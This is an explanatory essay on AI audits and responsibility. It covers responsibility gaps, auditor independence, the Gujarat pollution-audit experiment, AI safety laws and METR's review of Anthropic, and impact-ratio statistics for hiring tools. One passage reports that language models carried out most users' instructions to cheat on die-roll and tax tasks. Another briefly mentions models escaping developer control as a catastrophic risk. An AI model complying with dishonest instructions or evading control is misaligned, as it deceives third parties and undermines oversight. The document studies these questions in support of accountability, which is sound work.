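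Other philosophers point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everybody has taken reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable but object to letting technical experts decide which ones. They note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions of what is reasonable, partly because those opinions may favour the profession. The same worry applies when auditors decide how many errors a tool may make.

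An affected person's most useful reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A military commander may be unable to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, but can know before deploying it that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if the weapon then unlawfully kills civilians, the commander can be culpable for deploying it. They say the same of a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. California has taken a related position in law by barring defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. Even Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, though he treated this as a separate point.

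This reply works best when the deployer knew about the danger. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they don't know that it could. An employer that has seen a clean audit report might therefore claim that it didn't know about the danger.

### How an audit affects four kinds of gap

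Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They call it the culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm. An audit narrows this gap for the defects it finds, because the developer can no longer call them unpredictable, but leaves it open for defects outside the audit's scope. An audit that wrongly passes a system can widen the gap, because people who reasonably relied on the report gain an excuse they would not otherwise have had.

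The moral accountability gap is a loss of people's ability to explain their conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. An audit that measures error rates or impact ratios does little to close this gap. Auditors would help more if they also checked whether staff could explain individual results.

Citizens face a public accountability gap when a public agency can't explain its decisions to them or to a forum such as a parliament. Caseworkers who met claimants in person once had considerable discretion over benefits. Much of that discretion has passed to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and rarely meet the public. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the welfare systems of some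 US states. An audit narrows the gap if the agency publishes the report and officials have to answer questions about it, but a confidential audit just adds another private company that claimants can't question.

The active responsibility gap arises before any harm has occurred, when people who build or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil that duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that reducing her product's harmful effects is not her job. An audit can narrow this gap by telling such a manager what to watch for, but she may then conclude that watching is now the auditors' job, which would widen it.

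### When an audit removes an excuse

Audits bear most directly on the knowledge condition because they supply facts. An audit can therefore increase an organisation's responsibility.

Suppose auditors tell the developer that its screening tool often mistranscribes a regional accent, and the developer keeps selling the tool without fixing it or warning customers. Before the audit, the developer might have claimed that it didn't know about the problem. Now it knows that some applicants will receive false scores, and it can prevent this by fixing the software, warning its customers or withdrawing the product. It meets both of Matthias's conditions, so there is no responsibility gap. An employer that receives the same finding and keeps using the tool on applicants with that accent is in a similar position.

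A rival developer sells a tool with the same fault but has never tested it on accents. Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. Otherwise, this developer would be better off than the one that tested, and companies would have reason never to test. The rival knew that applicants would speak in many accents and that it had not tested for them, though it could have. It therefore had enough knowledge and control to be responsible when it decided to sell the tool, even though it could not have said which accent would cause trouble. Its decision resembles the commander's decision to deploy an unpredictable weapon.

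The two developers may not be equally to blame. Lawyers distinguish recklessness, which is consciously taking an unreasonable risk, from negligence. The developer that ignored the warning looks reckless, while its rival may have been only negligent. If the rival avoided testing because it suspected what the results would be, the two are about equally to blame. But if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the rival's failure to test made no difference to the applicant. Du and Chen separate breach from causation partly so that an investigator can record that someone breached a duty but the breach did not affect the outcome.

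A developer that tested properly and found nothing has the best excuse of the three. This excuse is the real protection an audit offers, but it depends on the quality of the tests and weakens as soon as complaints arrive.

The limits stated in a report also affect responsibility. If an employer read in ORCAA's report that HireVue had not yet looked at regional accents, it could not later claim to have assumed that someone had checked. An employer that never read the report would be in much the same position as the developer that never tested, because it could easily have found out about the gap.

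An error rate gives the employer less specific knowledge. If the employer scores 5,000 applicants with a tool that is right 94% of the time, it should expect about 300 wrong scores. It can't know in advance who will receive them, and Matthias is right that the percentage does not settle who is responsible for any one of them. But since the employer can foresee errors, it can arrange for a person to review scores that applicants dispute. If it doesn't, an applicant with a wrong score can reasonably blame it for the lack of review.

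### Experiments on delegation and dishonesty

People may also delegate to a machine because it lets them avoid saying exactly what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people in the United States each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest gave instructions to a simple computer program that reported for them.

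| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell furthest when participants could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to moral discomfort with giving an explicitly dishonest instruction, which a vague goal lets people avoid. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About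 half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, they did not ask the models to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. But across this task and another about declaring income for tax, the models carried out about 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. The models' compliance fell most when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

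The four main studies did not test the effect of an audit, so they can't show whether a certificate makes managers less careful or whether expecting an auditor to read their instructions makes them more honest. Either effect would fit the researchers' explanation, since a general pass could make it easier for managers to avoid thinking about what a tool does, and a detailed finding could make it harder. The participants were also members of the public playing for small sums, not managers choosing a product. Delegation does not always make people behave worse, and *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group faces a shared risk.

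A supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues comes closer to the situation of someone reading an audit report. Participants saw how various human and machine agents had reported die rolls in the past, then chose one to act for them. They preferred the dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They used accurate information about the agents' behaviour to find one that would cheat for them.

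## Choosing the auditor and the terms of the audit

A developer that can choose between auditors could, like those participants, look for one that will give it the result it wants. An employer that relies on the report then also relies on the developer's choice. Relying on both is reasonable only if the auditors could have found the problem and were free to report it. That depends on who selected and paid them, what standard they applied, what they could see, who could publish the findings and who had to act on them. The parties usually settle all this before the audit starts, and people who read only the finished report may never learn the terms.

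### Who selects the auditor and who pays

The developer in the screening case hired its own auditors. This is quick, and a developer will show more to people whose contract binds them to secrecy. But the developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors know this. If the employer commissions the audit, the auditors can test the cut-off the employer actually uses, and their client wants to hear about faults. However, the developer may refuse to open its software to a customer's auditors, and fifty customers might each pay for a similar audit. A public body could select the auditors, or it could license private bodies to certify products, as California's SB 813 proposed. That makes it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, but the public body has to be able to recognise a good one. Journalists and academics can decide for themselves to run an audit, but they get less access.

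Auditors paid by the company they audit have a reason to please it, especially if they hope for repeat business or sell it other services. If they were paid instead from a common fund, financed by a charge on every developer, their fees would not depend on the result. Governments and charities can also pay, but their money may run out. Auditors who are paid less than the tests cost will be tempted to skip some of them.

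### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change its audit system. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, private auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them, on average, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around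 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system that lasted two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
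3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing results that showed plants narrowly complying.

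Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. This was not just because better auditors joined the scheme. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at other plants. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

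About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat readings would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

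Much of the scheme could work for hiring tools. A city could charge every developer a fee, assign auditors from an approved list and have a second team recalculate one impact ratio in five. Repeating the work might be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a second team can run a fixed model again on the same data. But repeat tests only catch auditors who report false results. An auditor who wants to please a developer can report true results from a test that avoids the problem, for instance by leaving out regional accents. A second team that followed the same plan would get the same results. Gujarat's auditors had less room to do this, because the state dictated which pollutants they measured and set a limit for each.

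The experiment is a weaker guide to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of certified audit firms. Few companies build frontier models and few outsiders can assess them, so assigning an auditor at random might select an unqualified one. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water or electricity, and did so at least once to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. An honest report might change very little if the body receiving it lacked such power.

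### Whether a company-paid auditor can be independent

Some critics argue that an auditor paid by the company it audits can never be independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. On this view, even an honest auditor who hopes to keep a client may sincerely read an unclear result in the client's favour. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

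The usual reply is that companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and that rules make those auditors independent. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. It also restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI needs similar standards, and points out that the profession has spent decades developing them for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in the matter.

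The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both sides. Auditors there already worked under certification, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing their licence, and many misreported anyway. But the same firms reported much more honestly when their incentives changed, so their bias could be remedied. The experiment did not test a system like financial auditing, in which companies pay their auditors and somebody else checks the auditors' work, so it doesn't show whether that system is good enough. AI auditing mostly lacks even the oversight body that financial auditing has. If nobody has checked the auditors' work, an employer should give less weight to a pass from auditors whom the developer chose and paid.

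### What standard the auditor applies

A legislature can write the standard into law, as New York City did by requiring impact ratios for hiring tools. This makes results comparable, but it can focus attention on a test that misses the most important harm. A professional body can revise its standards faster, though the companies it covers may dominate the drafting. A company can also write its own standard, which makes sense when only the company understands a new technology well. But it can then pass the audit by promising very little.

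Frontier developers mostly write their own standards, partly because there is little agreement on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans to audit these companies are getting ahead of the science. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

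Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already regulated large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require yearly compliance audits by an independent third party. The threshold is $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that contributes to mass casualties by helping someone with a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The auditors check whether the company follows its own framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), so a company with a vague framework could find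 it easier to pass than one with a demanding one. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

The federal commitments are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have decided what standards the controls should meet, and they have no deadline for finishing. Desai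 objects that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise with either a three-month investigation or a few interviews.

Neither Illinois audits nor the accord covers fair hiring. If the developer had built its screening tool on a frontier model that passed an Illinois audit, the employer would learn something about the developer's precautions against catastrophe, but not whether the tool treats applicants with regional accents fairly.

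### What access allows auditors to conclude

Auditors with black-box access can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't see how it produces them. To test the screening tool, they could have people with different accents read out the same answers. If the scores consistently differed, they could conclude that the tool treats those accents differently. But they could not tell whether the speech software or the scoring model was at fault. If they never thought to test accents, they would miss the problem. They would also have to trust that the developer gave them the version it sells.

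White-box access covers the system's internal workings, such as its code and the numerical parameters it learned in training. The Northeastern University team that read pymetrics' source code had this kind of access. In the screening case, white-box access could let auditors trace the false scores to the speech software and search systematically for other inputs that make the tool fail. But a large model can have billions of parameters, which nobody can read like ordinary code, so auditors can't rule out faults just because they found none.

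Documentary access lets auditors read a company's internal records, usually alongside interviews with staff. Auditors can use it to work out what the company knew about a fault before it sold the product, which matters for deciding who was to blame. But the records may be incomplete, and a careful approval process can still produce a bad tool.

Anthropic has given outsiders unusually broad access to its documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has partnered with several developers on pilot risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, who received company equipment and workspace.

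Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

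Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR relied on interviews and Anthropic's records. METR neither asked to run the unreleased models nor ran them, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR could therefore analyse Anthropic's measurements but could not check them by running its own tests on those models.

The records let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks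 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Black-box tests of the models could not have revealed that the two versions of the report differed.

### Who may publish the findings

If the developer decides what to publish, it can release the audits it passes and withhold the ones it fails. Readers can trust the results more when the auditors decide, but the developer then has reason to show the auditors less. A common compromise is to let the auditors publish but allow the developer to remove confidential details.

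METR and Anthropic agreed to a version of this compromise. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

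Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which it is. METR's right to disclose redactions helps, because readers at least learn where evidence is missing. An employer that reads an audit of a hiring tool may not know whether the developer removed anything.

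METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It found, for example, that a survey on the use of models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the later assessment, though it used free credit for running the company's models. This is better than taking a fee, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its reports could stop inviting it.

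A company can also show the full evidence to selected people in confidence. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked again on 4 December 2026, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could question the company about evidence its competitors can't see. Similarly, an employer could sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full audit of its hiring tool.

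### Who must act on the findings

Auditors can usually recommend changes but can't make them. Gujarat's regulator had the power to act on audits, but before the experiment it considered them so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost.

Under the White House accord, each company's internal teams are to deal with the risks that assessors identify, and an independent committee of its board is to oversee the response. The companies aim for these committees to meet by 31 January 2027. A committee might overrule managers who want to ignore a finding, and it knows the business better than a regulator would. But it is still part of the company, and because the accord is voluntary, the company faces no legal penalty for doing nothing.

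The penalties under the Illinois law are modest. Latham & Watkins reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. People harmed by a model can't sue under the law. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows on 1 January 2028. Hiring an auditor is one of the developer's duties under the law and doesn't relieve it of the others.

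Without waiting for a regulator, an employer could use its contract to require the developer to report any bad finding within a week and fix the fault by an agreed date. The contract could also let the employer stop using the tool without penalty until the fault is fixed. The person who reads the audit report for the employer also needs the authority to suspend the tool. Otherwise, the tool may keep rejecting applicants after that person finds a serious problem.

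### Questions to have answered in writing

Before relying on an audit, the employer should put these questions to the developer and, if possible, to the auditors:

1. Who chose the auditors, and has the developer commissioned any other audits that it has not shared?
2. Who paid them, did any payment depend on the result, and what other work have they done for the developer? Did they help design anything they later assessed?
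3. What standard did they apply, who wrote it, and what could go wrong for applicants even if the tool met it?
4. Which version of the tool did they test, with which groups of applicants and at which cut-offs?
5. What did they ask to see, and what did the developer refuse to show them?
6. Has anyone independent repeated any of their tests?
7. Could the developer change or remove anything in the report, did it do so, and would the missing material affect the conclusions?
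8. Who has to fix the problems they found, by when, and how will the employer know that it has happened?

A developer may have good reasons not to answer some of these questions, such as protecting applicants' personal data. But if it refuses to explain what the auditors could not see or what it removed from their report, the employer should commission its own test or choose another tool.

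## Reading a pass: what a clean result shows and what it leaves open

Even if the developer answers all eight questions and the auditors are competent, properly paid and free to publish, the employer still has to work out what their conclusion covers. "Passed" is short for a more specific claim, such as "In March 2026, version 4.1 of the tool scored 6,000 past applicants for graduate posts. With the cut-off at the median score, it selected women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men." An employer that uses version 4.1, hires similar graduates and applies the same cut-off can rely quite heavily on that claim. An employer that sets a higher cut-off or recruits warehouse staff learns much less from it, and neither employer learns how the tool handles regional accents.

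The long version is worth writing out because the employer's use may differ from the audit in any of these details. If the report omits a detail, such as the cut-off, the employer should ask for it rather than assume the convenient answer.

### The impact ratio and its significance test

The four-fifths rule is a test for what American lawyers call adverse impact, and comes from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply it as two conditions. The impact ratio, which compares the selection rates of two groups, must be below 0.8, and the difference must also be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. They check the second condition with this formula:

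z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is that of the comparison group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The fraction divides the gap between the groups' selection rates by roughly the gap that chance would produce if the tool treated them alike. A difference counts as significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

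The result depends heavily on the number of applicants. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z is about 8, and the tool clearly fails. With 50 in each group, z is 1.8, so an auditor who requires both conditions would report no adverse impact, although the selection rates are the same. An employer should check the size of each group and treat "no significant difference" between groups of 50 as a lack of evidence.

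Tools that reject few people also pass easily. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, but the tool rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first. An applicant may care more about the comparison of rejection rates, which anyone can calculate from the same figures.

A low ratio is a sign of adverse impact, which Bommasani and colleagues explain can be enough to start an investigation and can count as evidence in a lawsuit, but does not necessarily make the employer's conduct illegal. The federal government has been reconsidering this branch of discrimination law since a 2025 executive order, and they describe the effect on future policy as unclear. Even if the law changes, the ratio remains a useful warning because it shows an employer where to look.

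### How a pooled result can hide a failing job

An auditor also has to decide which applications to count together. In an invented example, groups A and B each send 1,000 applications to each of two jobs, and one company's tool screens them all.

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
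| Both together | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,020 of 2,000 | 0.93 |

Across all jobs, the tool selects 55% of group A and 51% of group B, and passes comfortably. The finance job, tested on its own, fails. The tool favours group B for warehouse work and group A for finance, so most of the difference cancels out when the auditor combines the jobs. The arithmetic is correct, but group B's advantage in warehouse work doesn't help an applicant from group B who wants to work in finance.

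Auditors have a good reason to pool data across jobs. Many jobs attract too few applicants for a separate test to detect anything, and a larger sample gives a more stable result. But pooling makes sense only for jobs in which the tool behaves similarly, and the auditor can't know that without looking at each job separately. The simplest solution is to report both the pooled and the per-job figures.

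### Four million applications through one company's tool

Bommasani and colleagues found a large real-world case in records from pymetrics, the company whose hiring games a Northeastern University team had audited. The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

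They first pooled the applications for all positions, as pymetrics' own researchers had done in an earlier analysis, and the tool passed. It recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, the group with the highest rate, and every other group's rate was more than 80% of that rate. They then repeated the analysis for each position with enough applicants to test.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
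|---|---|---|
| Share of all applications recommended | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |

These counts are conservative. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants.

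The last two rows are easy to confuse. Of the applications from Black applicants, 26% went to positions where the system discriminated against their group, while nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to such positions. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports the 26% as a share of applicants. Neither figure is the number of people who lost out. If the tool had recommended each group at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, it would have put forward 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

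These results may not contradict the Northeastern audit, which pymetrics funded, even though the audit supported the company's claim to remove bias from its models. The auditors inspected seven models, and the later records include 555. The auditors also checked that pymetrics constrained the models to avoid adverse impact during training, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at what happened when people applied for jobs. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The people who later applied may have resembled neither group. That could explain why models that passed in training failed in use, but Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

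The study is limited to one company, whose games may work differently from tools that read CVs, and its data end in 2022. About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as belonging to any of the four racial groups it compares. The researchers expect this made them undercount adverse impact, since they could not test positions where too few people had answered. They counted every score below 0.5 as a rejection, but some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers. Nobody recorded whom the employers hired, and the researchers had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

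Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested to HCAMag that employers occasionally let through a small random sample of the people the algorithm would have rejected, and track how they perform. If they do as well as everyone else, the tool is turning away good candidates for no benefit. Bana also advised employers to require selection rates by position and group in their contracts. This matters because the official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let a developer merge data from many employers and positions. An employer that has only a pooled report can use it to choose between products, but should get the figures for its own jobs before it rejects anyone based on a score.

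Even a pass in every job would not show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere they apply. If four employers each independently rejected 42% of applicants, about the average in the pymetrics data, all four would reject roughly 3% of the people who applied to all of them. Among people who sent four applications through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues compared the records with a more exact version of this calculation. For every number of applications they examined, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Impact ratios can't detect this pattern because they compare groups. No single employer can control it either, because each sees only its own rejections.

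### How many failures a clean test can miss

Impact ratios measure selections and rejections, which happen often. Auditors may also look for rare and serious failures, such as a transcript that reverses the meaning of an applicant's answer. Suppose they run 1,000 recordings through the screening tool, compare each transcript with what the speaker said, and find no such error. The employer might conclude that the tool doesn't make such errors.

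The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. If the tool fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through one test without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be so lucky that it happened only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with failure rates below this limit but hard to reconcile with higher ones. At a rate of 0.3%, a million decisions would include about 3,000 failures.

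After n tests without a failure, 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. A stronger claim needs more tests. A developer who wants to show that its tool fails no more than once in a million decisions needs about three million clean tests. If auditors find one failure in n tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If ten people made a hundred recordings each, and errors depend mostly on the speaker's voice, the recordings provide closer to ten tests' worth of evidence than a thousand. Ten clean tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

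The recordings also need to be a random sample of the ones the employer will receive. If they are, and 2% of applicants have a particular regional accent, about 20 of the 1,000 recordings will have that accent. Twenty clean tests leave open a failure rate of up to 14% for those speakers, even if the tool is excellent overall. Auditors who suspect a problem with an accent should therefore test several hundred speakers who have it, even though the sample will no longer reflect the applicants as a whole.

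Failures also do not always occur at random. If applicants discover a phrase that raises their scores, they will share it, and a fault that never appeared in testing may soon affect thousands of decisions. Auditors can look for such weaknesses by trying to trick the tool, but the 3/n limit does not apply to them.

How much a clean test justifies relying on a system depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can catch it. An employer might accept a possible failure rate of 0.3% if every rejected applicant can have a person check the transcript. A hospital would have to be much more careful with an alarm that might fail to sound for three in every thousand deteriorating patients.

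### When the applicants or the model change

A test result can stop applying to a tool that has not changed. Suppose the speech software makes serious errors with 10% of applicants who have a regional accent and 1% of all others. If people with that accent make up 5% of the auditors' sample, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If the employer then opens an office in that region and people with the accent come to make up 60% of the employer's applicants, the rate rises to 6.4%.

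The employer can do this calculation itself if the auditors have reported each group's error rate separately. It multiplies each rate by that group's share of its own applicants and adds the results. The overall figure alone isn't enough, which is a good reason to ask for the breakdown. The method also doesn't work if the new applicants differ in some way the auditors never measured, such as using cheap phones in noisy rooms, and the employer then needs a new test.

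After a software update, the employer may be relying on a report about a version it no longer uses. The old report is still good evidence if the developer changed only the colour of a button, but if the scoring model was retrained, the report shows mainly that the developer was able to build a tool that passed.

The impact ratio alone can't show how many decisions an update has changed. Suppose a new version rejects 200 men and 200 women whom the old version would have selected, and selects 200 other men and 200 other women in their place. Both groups' selection rates stay the same, but 800 people get a different answer. To detect this, the developer can run the same applicants through both versions and count the changed outcomes. This is a practical request, since pymetrics ran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models for Bommasani and colleagues and returned results for 939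 people. Before accepting an update, an employer could ask for the two versions to be compared on last year's applicants, then read some of the changed cases to see whether the new answers make sense.

### When the standard leaves out the question

Auditors can test the right version of a system on the right people and still miss something important because the standard does not require them to check it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from American crime laboratories. The laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse crime-scene DNA, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if a suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if only other people did. By March 2025, 91 American laboratories were using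 STRmix, one of the two leading products.

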